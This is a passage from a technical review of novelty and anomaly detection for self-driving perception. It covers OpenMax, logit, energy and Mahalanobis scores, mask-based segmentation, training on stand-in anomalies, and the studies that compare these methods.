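1. Run the training images through the network, keep the correctly classified ones, and average their logit vectors. The average records a pattern across all classes. Images of hammerhead sharks, for instance, also produce fairly high logits for other sharks and for whales, and low ones for baseballs.
2. Measure how far each of these images lies from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. This gives a function $F(d)$ that is close to 0 at ordinary distances and close to 1 at distances that hardly any training image reaches.

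Three more steps follow for every new input:

3. Rank the classes by logit. For each of the top $\alpha$ classes (ten in the paper), take the distance $d_i$ to that class's average and compute a weight $\omega_i = 1-\frac{\alpha-i}{\alpha}F_i(d_i)$, where $i$ is the rank.
4. Multiply each logit $v_i$ by its weight, and give the amount removed to a new "unknown" class: $\hat v_0=\sum_i v_i(1-\omega_i)$.
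5. Apply softmax to the known classes and the unknown class together. Reject the input if the unknown class wins or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

(The algorithm as printed has $1-F$ where step 3 has $F$, which would penalise typical inputs. The formula here follows the paper's explanation.)

In a network with three classes and $\alpha=3$, an object might have logits of 10 for car, 2 for lorry and 1 for pedestrian. If the object lies far from both the typical car ($F=0.95$) and the typical lorry ($F=0.9$), OpenMax cuts the car logit to 3.67 and the lorry logit to 1.4. The unknown class receives the 6.93 removed from these two logits and ends up with a probability of 96%. If the object instead lies close to the typical car ($F=0.05$), the car logit falls only to 9.67 and the car class keeps a probability of 99.9%.

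Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images with a network trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large photo collection. The test set had 50,000 images of known categories, 15,000 of unseen categories, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are synthetic patterns that networks classify confidently although people recognize nothing in them. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, or 4.3% of the set. Since it was particularly good at rejecting fooling images, the gain on real unfamiliar objects was probably smaller.

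The method often failed to flag unknown classes that resemble known ones. An unfamiliar species of shark produces nearly the same pattern of logits as a familiar one, so its distance from the average is not unusually large. A rickshaw might be mistaken for a car for the same reason.

### Four common scores

Most later methods drop the extra class and compute one anomaly score per image, object or pixel. Four scores recur in the literature. In the formulas below, $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$, $p_k$ is its softmax probability, $h$ is a feature vector from inside the network, and $T$ is a "temperature", usually 1.

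| Name | Anomaly score | When it is high |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | $-\max_k p_k$ | No known class clearly beats the others |
| Maximum logit | $-\max_k z_k$ | No known class has strong support |
| Energy | $-T\log\sum_k e^{z_k/T}$ | The known classes have little support in total |
| Mahalanobis distance | $\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$ | The features lie far from every class average $\mu_c$ |

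The softmax score comes from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which already warned that the probability is a misleading measure of confidence when taken by itself. It can still rank inputs, because known ones tend to get higher probabilities than unknown ones. Its weakness shows in three made-up objects:

| Logits | Top softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy |
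|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 1) | 0.9995 | 10 | −10.00 |
| (3, −5, −6) | 0.9995 | 3 | −3.00 |
| (8, 8, 0) | 0.4999 | 8 | −8.69 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. In each of the first two rows, the winning class leads the others by 8 and 9, so the probabilities are identical. The network has much weaker evidence for any class in the second row, but only the raw logits show this. The third row could be a van that the network cannot distinguish from a minibus. Both classes have strong support but split the probability, so by softmax score the familiar van looks more likely to be unknown than the poorly supported object in the second row.

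Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed the maximum logit because, they argued, low confidence among many similar classes often means only that the exact class is hard to determine. The gain over softmax varied with the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the average AUROC was 90.1% for softmax and 90.2% for the maximum logit. On Places365, which has 365 scene types, the maximum logit raised the average from 76% to 86%. Much of that gain came from artificial inputs such as computer-generated blobs. On photographs of unfamiliar kinds of scene, AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%.

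The energy score is closely related. Its negative always lies between the maximum logit and the maximum logit plus $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. With the 19 classes of Cityscapes, the two can differ by at most 2.9. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, who proposed it, also derived its relation to softmax. With $T=1$,

$$\log \max_k p_k = \max_k z_k + E$$

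where $E$ is the energy. Familiar inputs tend to have a higher maximum logit and a lower energy, so in the softmax score the two signals partly cancel. In one of their examples, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a known image a top probability of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to separate. Over six collections of unknown images, the threshold that accepted 95% of the known images let through 51% of the unknown ones with softmax and 33% with energy. The average AUROC improved by only one percentage point, and on two of the six collections it fell.

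Applying these scores pixel by pixel to street scenes is further complicated because some classes usually have larger logits than others. *From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025) describes a remedy called standardised max logits, which subtracts the predicted class's typical maximum logit from the pixel's maximum logit and divides by the class's usual spread. If road pixels normally score around 12 with a spread of 2, and bicycle pixels around 6 with the same spread, a score of 6 is ordinary for a bicycle but three spreads below normal for road. The survey also covers ODIN, which changes the input slightly to raise the top softmax probability. This probability tends to rise more for known inputs than for unknown ones, which widens the gap between them.

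The Mahalanobis score uses features from inside the network, which retain more information than the logits. It measures distance from the class averages relative to the normal variation in each direction. If one feature has a variance of 4 within the known classes and another has a variance of 0.25, a deviation of 2 contributes $2^2/4=1$ for the first feature and $2^2/0.25=16$ for the second. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) computes this kind of distance at several layers of the network and combines the results. The class averages may matter less than the formula suggests. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) tested a version that ignores the classes and found that it worked about as well, which suggests that the score does not depend on how confident the classification is. Computing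 the score requires access to the training data, which a carmaker that buys its perception software from a supplier may not have.

The best score for detecting unknown objects depends on the type of object. Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, inserted unknown objects into lidar scans and kept those that a standard detector mistook for a car, pedestrian or cyclist. The detector had already mistaken a real bike rack for a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.86. On roadside objects like this, the softmax score reached an AUROC of 83%, against 92% for a normalising flow, a model that estimates how common a feature vector is among known objects. On objects that the original dataset leaves out of its scoring, softmax did better, with 96% against 86% for the flow. Mahalanobis distance did best on unusual vehicles, such as diggers,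 and worst of the three on the roadside objects. Developers therefore need some idea of what the cars will meet to choose the right score, although a novelty detector is supposed to make that unnecessary.

Like other scores attached to boxes, these cannot flag an object the detector missed, which is one reason so much driving research scores pixels instead.

### From pixels to masks

Pixel scores produce many false alarms along the borders between known classes. Where a car meets the road, a pixel contains some of each, and a pixel-by-pixel classifier divides its probability between the two classes. The highest class probability drops to about one half, so a thin outline around the car appears anomalous. Street scenes contain many such borders, and their outlines can cover more pixels than a small obstacle does.

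Newer segmentation networks propose a set of masks, often 100, and classify each mask as a whole. Mask $q$ has a soft outline $m_q(x)$, between 0 and 1 at each pixel $x$, and a probability $p_q(k)$ for each class $k$, with "no object" as a further option. The support for class $k$ at a pixel is

$$S_k(x)=\sum_q p_q(k)\,m_q(x)$$

Unlike softmax probabilities, these supports do not have to add up to one, so a pixel can have almost no support from any class. The made-up values below illustrate the difference.

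| Pixel | Support for road | Support for car | Largest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the lane | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Border between car and road | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Mattress | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

RbA (2023), short for "rejected by all", limits each class's support with a squashing function, adds the results over all known classes and flags pixels with a low total. It does not flag the border pixel, which has a high total, but it does flag the mattress, which has little support from any class. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still uses RbA as a baseline.

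Mask2Anomaly (2023) scores each pixel as one minus its largest class support, $1-\max_k S_k(x)$, which on its own would still give the border pixel a score of 0.5. It reduces false alarms by giving each mask a single classification, so uncertainty about the class no longer varies from pixel to pixel inside an object. A final step also removes flags from regions that the network confidently classifies as background, such as sky or vegetation.

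Prior2Former (2025) distinguishes between two causes of an intermediate mask value. It describes each pixel's membership of a mask with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters work like counts of evidence for and against membership. Beta(20, 20) and Beta(1, 1) both have a mean of 0.5, but the first represents plenty of conflicting evidence, as expected at a border, and the second almost no evidence, as expected on an unfamiliar object. The method flags pixels that lack evidence and is trained without examples of anomalies.

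All three depend on the masks for known classes leaving out the unknown object. If the road mask covers a thin grey mattress, every pixel of the mattress scores highly as road, so none is flagged as unknown.

Borders remain difficult even for a much larger model. Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, used SAM 2, a general-purpose model that outlines whatever a user points at. They marked three points low in the image, where the road should be, as "road" and two points higher up as "not road". The model returned a road logit $\ell$ for each pixel, and they used $1-\sigma(\ell)$ as the anomaly score, where the sigmoid $\sigma$ turns the logit into a probability. The road masks tended to stop a few pixels short of kerbs and guardrails, which left thin strips along the edge that were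 falsely flagged as anomalies.

They corrected this by widening the road mask by ten pixels. They then grouped the remaining flagged pixels into connected regions and filtered whole regions, because filtering single pixels had broken real objects into pieces. This filter kept regions whose estimated depth differed enough from that of the surrounding road, which removed manhole covers and lane markings.

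Each step has a drawback. The widened mask can cover a small obstacle beside the kerb. An object very close to the car can cover one of the points meant to mark road. A flooded lane is about as flat as dry road, so the depth check would probably discard it. The method measures only resemblance to road, so it would presumably flag a parked car as readily as a mattress, which makes it close to a class-free obstacle detector.

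### Reconstructing the normal scene

Another family of novelty detectors tries to reproduce the input. Engineers train a network to compress and rebuild images of only normal street scenes. They expect it to rebuild an unfamiliar object, such as a mattress, badly, so that the difference between the image and its copy marks the anomaly.

This works fairly well on factory products, which look much alike. Hendrycks and colleagues considered street scenes less suitable because their layout and lighting vary so much. In *AD4AD*, Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026) point out the opposite problem, that such networks often learn to copy images in general and then reproduce the anomaly almost perfectly too.

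Some newer methods rebuild features instead of pixels. In Dinomaly, a fixed pretrained network turns the image into features, and a second network learns to reproduce these features from normal scenes only. Unfamiliar objects should produce a mismatch. Genilotti and colleagues tested Dinomaly, an older feature-rebuilding method called RD4AD and six other anomaly detectors on AnoVox, a dataset from the CARLA simulator. None of the eight rebuilds whole images, so the test covers only the newer form of the idea. It used 1,850 frames from ten road scenes, about 15% of them with an anomaly, and the detectors trained only on normal frames. These are some of the results with DeiT-Small, a mid-sized pretrained network, as the source of features:

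| Method | How it works | AUROC for whole images | AP for pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinomaly | Rebuilds features | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| RD4AD | Rebuilds features | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| PaDiM | Mahalanobis distance at each image position | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| PatchCore | Distance to the nearest stored normal patch | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Nearly every method in the table could detect that a frame contained something unusual, but locating it was much harder, and a planner can do little with a warning that lacks a location. PatchCore was almost perfect at flagging whole images but close to useless at identifying the unusual pixels, which the paper attributes to its stored patches, which don't record where in the scene they belong.

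Dinomaly did much better, and a smaller version matched its pixel score while taking 19 milliseconds per image on an ordinary Intel processor. It tended to miss objects that covered only a few pixels, and its maps were inaccurate on bends. Distant objects cover few pixels, and they are the ones a car on a motorway most needs to find early, since it travels more than 30 metres every second. Ten simulated scenes are also a narrow definition of normal, so all the methods would probably score lower on real streets.

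### Whether the scores measure the right thing

The methods so far differ in how they compute resemblance. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to the whole approach because it doesn't measure what a developer wants to know, which is whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. Logit scores measure how uncertain the network is about which known label to assign, and as an older survey, *Learning and the Unknown*, put it, "uncertain is not unknown". Feature scores measure distance in a space that the network learned for telling the known labels apart. Either kind of score can therefore be wrong about novelty even when it works as designed.

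A network may not learn the features needed to tell an unknown object from a known class. In a small experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then gave it dogs. The network could separate cats from vehicles without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs, so its features for the two animals overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Similarly, a driving network that has learned to separate cyclists from cars and lorries may have no features that separate a cyclist from a horse and rider.

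Li and colleagues built what they call an oracle to find out how much of the error any feature score could avoid. For each pairing of four networks trained on ImageNet with three collections of images from outside its classes, they trained a linear classifier to separate the known from the unknown images by their features. A real novelty detector could not be trained this way, because the training requires examples of the unknown. Even so, the oracle did not cleanly separate the harder collections from the known images. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot.

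Irrelevant features caused a second part of the error. Mahalanobis distance uses all directions in feature space, and most of them do not help to identify a given kind of unknown. When the researchers kept only the most useful directions, which they again chose by looking at the unknown images, its AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. However, the 32 directions that worked best for one collection made detection worse on the other two, so tuning the score for fallen cargo could make it worse at detecting animals.

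The logit scores can flag known objects and miss unknown ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and networks are unsure which to choose. Although these images show known classes, the logit scores reached an AUROC of only about 0.6 when Li and colleagues compared them with images of unknown classes. In traffic, a person pushing a bicycle might cause the same problem, being part pedestrian and part cyclist. Networks can also be confident about unknown objects. A small network trained to separate cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks with the same confidence as real trucks. Across 14 larger networks and three collections, the threshold that accepted 95% of known images also accepted 66.5% of unknown ones with the softmax score, and over 60% with the maximum logit and the energy score.

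Several popular remedies do not fix the mismatch. Adding a logit score to a feature score helped on images of textures but not reliably elsewhere. Measuring disagreement among several trained networks captures uncertainty from limited data, which shrinks as the known training data grow, even though the unknown objects remain just as unknown. Li and colleagues also tested training with examples of unknown objects, which has other difficulties.

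Models that estimate the probability density of the known data, such as normalising flows, do not depend on labels, but a low density $p(x)$ does not make an input likely to be unknown. That depends on the ratio $p(x\mid\text{unknown})/p(x)$, whose numerator is not known. Li and colleagues illustrate this with known data drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 and unknown data from one centred on 2. A perfect model of the known data gives −2 and 2 the same score and reaches an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks points by how far right they are and reaches 0.92. The perfect model does worse because it also flags points far to the left, where almost no unknown data occur.

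### What large pretrained models change

The best reply to this objection is that its strongest examples use networks that have learned very little. Training a network only to separate aeroplanes, cats and trucks does not require it to represent dogs. Models trained on huge image collections are more likely to represent them, particularly if the training uses no class labels. DINOv2, a family of such models, learns from images alone, so its features do not depend on any list of road users.

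The measurements in the same paper support this reply to a large extent. With a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, the share of unknown images that pass the maximum-logit test fell as follows:

| Unknown images | ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | Largest DINOv2 model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD (objects outside the 1,000 classes) | 80% | 45% |
| Textures | 54% | 34% |

The oracle also had an error of only a little over 5% on ImageNet-OOD when it used the largest model's features. Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining generally helps. They show that some errors will remain, but how many has to be measured. A detector that catches half of the unknown objects is still useful if its false alarms are manageable.

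Driving also allows a narrower test, because a car does not need to separate everything familiar from everything unfamiliar. Varghese and colleagues compare pixels only with road, which looks fairly consistent and which a large model represents well. This avoids much of the mismatch, but it misses anything beside the road and anything that looks like the road surface.

The reply leaves much of the objection unanswered. Li and colleagues found that even with the largest models, the best available score fell well short of the oracle, mostly because of irrelevant features. The models' features contained useful information, but no method could tell in advance which of them to use. Some of the measured gain may also come from familiarity, since the images in ImageNet-OOD come from a larger collection, ImageNet-21K, and networks trained on that collection improved sharply on the test. This is encouraging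 for detecting loose horses, which appear in many photographs. It is weaker evidence for detecting an object that has rarely been photographed, or a familiar one in an unfamiliar state, such as a lorry on its side.

The thresholds also allow many false flags, since accepting 95% of known images means flagging one in twenty. If the same rate held for objects in traffic, a street with twenty ordinary road users in view would produce about one false flag per frame. A car would need a threshold that flags far fewer known objects, but that threshold would miss more unknown objects than the table shows.

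Finally, engineers try to keep a network's predictions stable when the light, the weather or the camera changes. Li and colleagues point out that this works directly against using those predictions to detect such changes. A car mostly benefits from a detector that does not react to light rain, since rain alone is rarely a reason to stop. But a flooded lane can look much like a wet one, and a network trained to disregard reflections on the road may also miss the flood.

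## Training a detector on stand-in anomalies

The novelty detectors described so far learn only from normal data. Engineers can also train a network on stand-in anomalies, which are objects that do not belong in traffic, such as sofas and birds cut from ordinary photo collections. The network learns to flag them all as "unknown", as a generic detector would, so they need no class labels. But someone still has to choose the examples in advance, as with a specific model. Developers hope that the network will also flag objects that were not among the stand-ins, such as a mattress or a loose horse.

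### Outlier exposure

The best-known version is outlier exposure, which Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2018. It keeps the list of classes as it is and trains the network to be undecided about the stand-ins. Li and colleagues write the training loss as

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\,\ell(f(x),y)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\,\ell(f(x'),u)$$

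Here $D_{\text{in}}$ is the labelled normal data, $D_{\text{out}}$ is the set of stand-ins, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the network's output $f$ moves away from the target. The target $u$ gives each of the $K$ classes the same probability, $1/K$. The constant $\alpha$, which was 0.5 in their experiments, sets how much the stand-ins count.

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is $-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\log p_k$ for each stand-in, which is smallest when the network gives all classes equal probability. With three classes, a confident output of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has a loss of 3.08, a hesitant one of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has a loss of 1.17, and an even split has a loss of 1.10. After training, the network can use the same scores as before, such as a low top softmax probability, to flag inputs.

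With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this loss has an exact solution. Let $r(x)=p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$ measure how common an input is among the stand-ins relative to the normal data, and let $p(k\mid x)$ be the true class probabilities for normal data. The network's output for class $k$ is then

$$q_k(x)=\frac{p(k\mid x)+\alpha\,r(x)/K}{1+\alpha\,r(x)}$$

Where stand-ins never occur, $r$ is 0 and the network gives the ordinary class probabilities. Where they are very common, the probability of every class approaches $1/K$. With 19 classes and $\alpha=0.5$, an input whose only possible known class is car gets a top probability of 1 at $r=0$, 0.68 at $r=1$ and 0.21 at $r=10$.

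Outlier exposure does not remove the false outlines around known objects, because a pixel on the border between a car and the road has a top probability of about 0.5 even at $r=0$. Under the formula, a clear car pixel would need an $r$ of about 2.2 to get the same score.

### An extra class or a separate output

One remedy is to give the network a separate output for the stand-ins. Bevandić (2023), in *Open-set segmentation of images by means of negative examples*, compared four designs. All of them learned the Cityscapes classes from Vistas, a large collection of street images from around the world, and took their stand-ins from ImageNet. The test images were road scenes from WildDash, a collection chosen for its difficult conditions, with animals pasted in. The last column gives the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures how well each network still segments the known classes.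 It is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes.

| Design | Use of the stand-ins | AP on pasted animals | mIoU on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, softmax score | None | 5.0% | 50.6% |
| Outlier exposure | Pushes class probabilities towards an even split | 33.8% | 47.8% |
| Extra "unknown" class | Adds them as one more class | 25.6% | 46.2% |
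| One yes/no output per class | Adds them as counterexamples to every class | 49.1% | 43.4% |
| Separate "unknown" output | Trains a second output, which the class output ignores | 34.9% | 47.9% |

All four designs detected the animals far better than the ordinary network and segmented the known classes somewhat worse. The yes/no outputs were the best at detection and the worst at segmentation. Outlier exposure and the separate output scored almost the same, with a gap much smaller than the variation between random placements of the animals, but in the example images the separate output produced fewer false flags along borders. This output learns only to distinguish normal pixels from stand-ins, and a pixel that is half car and half road is still normal.

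The probability of the extra "unknown" class can be a misleading anomaly score. Suppose a network with two known classes gives one pixel the probabilities (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), where the last is "unknown", and another pixel (0.1, 0.47, 0.43). Only the first pixel is classified as unknown, although the second has the higher unknown probability. Bevandić therefore divides the unknown probability by the sum of that probability and the highest known-class probability. This gives $0.4/(0.4+0.3)=0.57$ for the first pixel and $0.43/(0.43+0.47)=0.48$ for the second, so the pixel classified as unknown gets the higher score.

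### Pasting objects into road scenes

A real anomaly usually fills a small part of an otherwise normal image, whereas a stand-in from a photo collection is a whole picture. Bevandić first trained a detector on whole street images and whole stand-in images. It separated street scenes from indoor photographs with an AP of 99%, but its AP was only 13% on large animals pasted into street images and 2% on smaller ones. Adding training images with a shrunken stand-in pasted at a random place in a street scene raised these figures to 88% and 79%.

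The size and outline of the pasted pieces also matter. Bevandić tested this on 100 images from Fishyscapes Lost and Found, which show real obstacles on the road. The training changes below are cumulative.

| Training | AP on real obstacles |
|---|---|
| Rectangular pieces of one fixed size | 13.2% |
| Street images also enlarged at random | 25.4% |
| Pieces of random size | 36.9% |
| Pieces cut along the object's outline | 50.3% |

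The last step changed both the shape of the stand-ins and their source. Exact outlines require pixel-level labels, which ImageNet lacks, so the stand-ins came from ADE20K, a smaller collection of indoor and outdoor scenes. Bevandić credits the irregular shapes with the gain, but the experiment does not separate the effect of shape from that of the new source.

Pasting also leaves traces, such as a sharp edge or a change in lighting, and a network may learn to detect those instead of the object. Bevandić checked for this by pasting ordinary road objects, which a good novelty detector should ignore. The AP for finding the pasted area was 8% when both object and background came from Cityscapes, 20% when an object was moved to another place in the same Vistas image, and 34% when a Vistas object was pasted into a Cityscapes image. For a detector trained without pasting, the figures were 2%, 4%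 and 9%. The detector trained with pasting had clearly learned something about pasting, although it responded much more strongly to the animals. Results on real obstacles are therefore better evidence than results on pasted ones.

Photo collections also contain things that are common on roads. ImageNet has categories for cabs, streetcars and tow trucks, and many of its other photographs have trees or buildings in the background. Using these as stand-ins pushes the detector to flag ordinary objects as anomalies. Bevandić reduced the problem by using only the part of each ImageNet picture inside a labelled object's box. This left detection of the pasted animals unchanged and raised mIoU on the known classes from 43.7% to 47.2%.

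### Synthesised outliers

Developers can also generate stand-in anomalies. The simplest method gives every pixel a random value, but the result looks like television static, and a network can learn to distinguish static from a street without learning anything that helps it detect real unknown objects, such as mattresses. More complex methods train a generative model to produce images at the edge of the normal data, where the boundary between normal and unknown should lie.

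Bevandić's review found generating stand-in anomalies practical only for small images. In earlier experiments on images of that kind, varied real photographs had worked better than generated ones. Small generated objects could still be pasted into full-size street scenes. Generators have improved a great deal since. OpenLongTail, a 2026 system that fills in missing camera views of rare events, produces whole driving scenes, so image size is probably no longer the main obstacle, though developers would still have to decide what to generate.

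### Every detector assumes some kind of anomaly

The choice of stand-ins matters for a reason that does not depend on any particular network. Suppose engineers accept false alarms on 5% of normal inputs and want the highest recall possible. Flagging a small region around $x$ uses up some of the false-alarm budget, in proportion to $p(x\mid\text{normal})$, and gains recall in proportion to $p(x\mid\text{anomaly})$. They should start with the regions that offer the most recall per false alarm and stop when the budget runs out. The best anomaly score is therefore the ratio

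$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{anomaly})}{p(x\mid\text{normal})}$$

Statisticians call this result the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Training on stand-ins uses the same ratio, written $r(x)$ in the outlier exposure formula, but replaces the unknown distribution of real anomalies in the numerator with the distribution of the stand-ins.

A detector trained only on normal data makes an assumption about anomalies too, as Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, showed. They describe normal data by a density $h$ measured relative to a reference distribution $\mu$, and call $x$ anomalous if $h(x)\le\rho$ for some threshold $\rho$. Now label the real data "normal", draw artificial examples from $\mu$, label those "anomalous", and mix the two in proportions $s$ and $1-s$. The probability that an example at $x$ is a normal one is

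$$P(\text{normal}\mid x)=\frac{s\,h(x)}{s\,h(x)+1-s}$$

With $s=1/(1+\rho)$, this exceeds one half exactly when $h(x)>\rho$. An ideal classifier trained on the mixture therefore flags the same inputs as the density threshold, with $\mu$ as the distribution of anomalies. If $\mu$ is uniform, the numerator of the ratio is constant, and the score depends only on how rare $x$ is among normal data. Steinwart and colleagues point out that many popular methods, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly assume that $\mu$ is uniform.

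Whether a distribution is uniform also depends on the measurement scale. Suppose the density of normal objects is 0.2 per metre at a length of 0.5 m and 0.05 per metre at 5 m. A density threshold flags the longer object first because its density is lower. If engineers measure length on a logarithmic scale instead, each density is multiplied by the length, which gives 0.1 for the short object and 0.25 for the long one. The threshold then flags the short object first. The ratio of two densities does not have this problem, because the change of scale multiplies both densities at a given length by the same factor.

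A one-dimensional example shows how a wrong assumption hurts detection. Let normal data follow $N(0,1)$, a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If all the stand-ins follow $N(2,1)$, the ratio is $e^{2x-2}$, which rises steadily with $x$, so the best detector flags everything above a threshold. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 1.645. The table compares this detector with three alternatives at the same false-alarm rate.

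| Assumed anomalies | Inputs flagged | Recall for anomalies at $N(2,1)$ | Recall for anomalies at $N(-2,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at $N(2,1)$ | $x>1.645$ | 64% | 0.01% |
| 90% at $N(2,1)$, 10% at $N(-2,1)$ | $x>1.67$ or $x<-2.77$ | 63% | 22% |
| Half at each | $x>1.96$ or $x<-1.96$ | 52% | 52% |
| Uniform (density threshold) | $x>1.96$ or $x<-1.96$ | 52% | 52% |

The first detector beats the density threshold by 12 percentage points if the anomalies turn out as expected, but is almost useless if they lie on the other side. In the second row, moving a tenth of the stand-ins to the other side lowers recall by one percentage point on the right and raises it by 22 on the left. A little variety among the stand-ins can therefore improve recall on unexpected anomalies much more than it reduces recall on expected ones.

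The uniform assumption seems sensible with one feature, but with many features it makes the detector miss more anomalies, because the detector has to spread its false alarms over every direction in which an anomaly might differ. Suppose normal data follow a standard bell curve in each of ten independent features, and the anomalies are shifted by 2 in one direction. The density threshold then catches only about 21% of the anomalies, and with a hundred features it catches about 9%. A detector trained on stand-ins with the right shift catches 64% in both cases. Image networks use hundreds of features or more, so even roughly suitable stand-ins could help a great deal.

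The ratio is undefined where neither normal data nor stand-ins occur, and a real mattress or horse may well fall there. A trained network's output for such an input depends on how the network extrapolates, which only experiments can show.

### When labelled anomalies make detection worse

Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, tested this on small greyscale pictures of clothing. Tops were the normal class. A detector called Deep SVDD learned from 6,000 of them to map tops to points close to a fixed centre. A picture's distance from that centre was its anomaly score. A variant, Deep SAD, also learned from 600 labelled anomalies of one kind. The researchers set each threshold to give 5% false alarms and measured recall for every other kind of clothing. In the last column, half of the labelled anomalies were shirts and half were sneakers.

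| Test class | Tops only | Tops and shirts | Tops and sneakers | Tops and both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |

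Training on shirts greatly improved detection of pullovers and coats, which look like shirts. But the share of boots detected fell from 92% to 29%, although boots look nothing like tops. Training on sneakers did almost no harm. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in satellite images and radio signals, and they explain that anomalies close to the normal data cause a larger change in the score. To separate shirts from tops, the network has to rely on fine differences, and it may then stop using the coarse ones that distinguish boots from tops.

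Mixing sneakers and shirts in the labelled anomalies restored most of the lost detection performance, as the one-dimensional example would suggest. Even when sneakers made up a tenth of the labelled anomalies, the detector caught all the sneakers in the test and still caught 70% of the shirts. Detection of trousers, which resemble neither kind, got worse in every mixture.

The size of the harm also depends on the detector. With autoencoders, which score an image by how badly they reproduce it, training on shirts reduced recall for boots by only eight points, from 98% to 90%. The networks were small and the pictures simple, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a modern driving system would perform. But the results do suggest that training on stand-ins chosen to look like the road surface, such as flat grey debris, might improve detection of a thin mattress while worsening detection of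 something as obvious as a horse.

A developer could miss such a loss. Ye and colleagues derived how many test samples are enough to measure a change in recall to within an error of $\varepsilon$. If a share $a$ of the samples are anomalies, their bound grows in proportion to $1/(a^2\varepsilon^2)$. The test set also has to include the kinds of anomaly that the detector now misses more often, which nobody may have thought to collect.

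Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024), in *Reimagining Anomalies*, give an even simpler example of narrow stand-ins. They treated handwritten digits as normal if they were red or were ones, and as anomalies otherwise. A classifier trained with varied coloured letters as stand-ins reached an AUROC of 98%, but one trained on real anomalies that were all blue reached only 75%. To find out why, they used a second network to alter each anomaly until the classifier labelled it normal. For colours other than blue, the altered images often did not look normal to a person, which suggests that the classifier had mostly learned to detect blue.

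The same paper provides evidence for broad stand-ins from an experiment on traffic signs. The researchers treated certain German signs, such as speed limits, as normal and the rest as anomalies. Deep SVDD, trained on the normal signs alone, averaged an AUROC of 58%. A closely related method that also trained on small photographs of everyday things reached 93%. The photographs were not chosen to resemble unfamiliar signs, so a stand-in can help even when it looks little like the test anomalies.

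The extra "unknown" class similarly depends on its training examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown", and tested it on the other classes in CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the unknown class, since they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Li and colleagues conclude that the extra class works only when its training examples are very similar to the unknown objects that appear later, which they consider unrealistic in fields such as autonomous driving.

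That conclusion is probably too strong, since two kinds of stand-in are very few and a road detector can draw on a thousand categories from ImageNet. But the detector failed on hamsters because they resemble a known class more than they resemble any stand-in, and adding categories may not change that. A horse and rider, which resembles a cyclist, could pose the same problem for a car.

Bevandić's road experiments also show that results depend on the stand-ins. On WildDash scenes with pasted animals, stand-ins from ImageNet gave an AP of 36%, compared with 16% for stand-ins from ADE20K. ImageNet contains many animal categories, so its stand-ins were more like the pasted animals. On real obstacles in Lost and Found, the detector trained with ADE20K cut-outs did better. A developer who picks stand-ins by their score on one benchmark is therefore partly choosing which anomalies to detect.

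The normal data matter just as much, since they form the denominator of the ratio. Cityscapes shows mostly German cities by day and in good weather, and when Bevandić used it as the only normal data, the detector flagged almost everything in WildDash as unknown. Replacing Cityscapes with the more varied Vistas images raised the AP on pasted animals from 13% to 36%.

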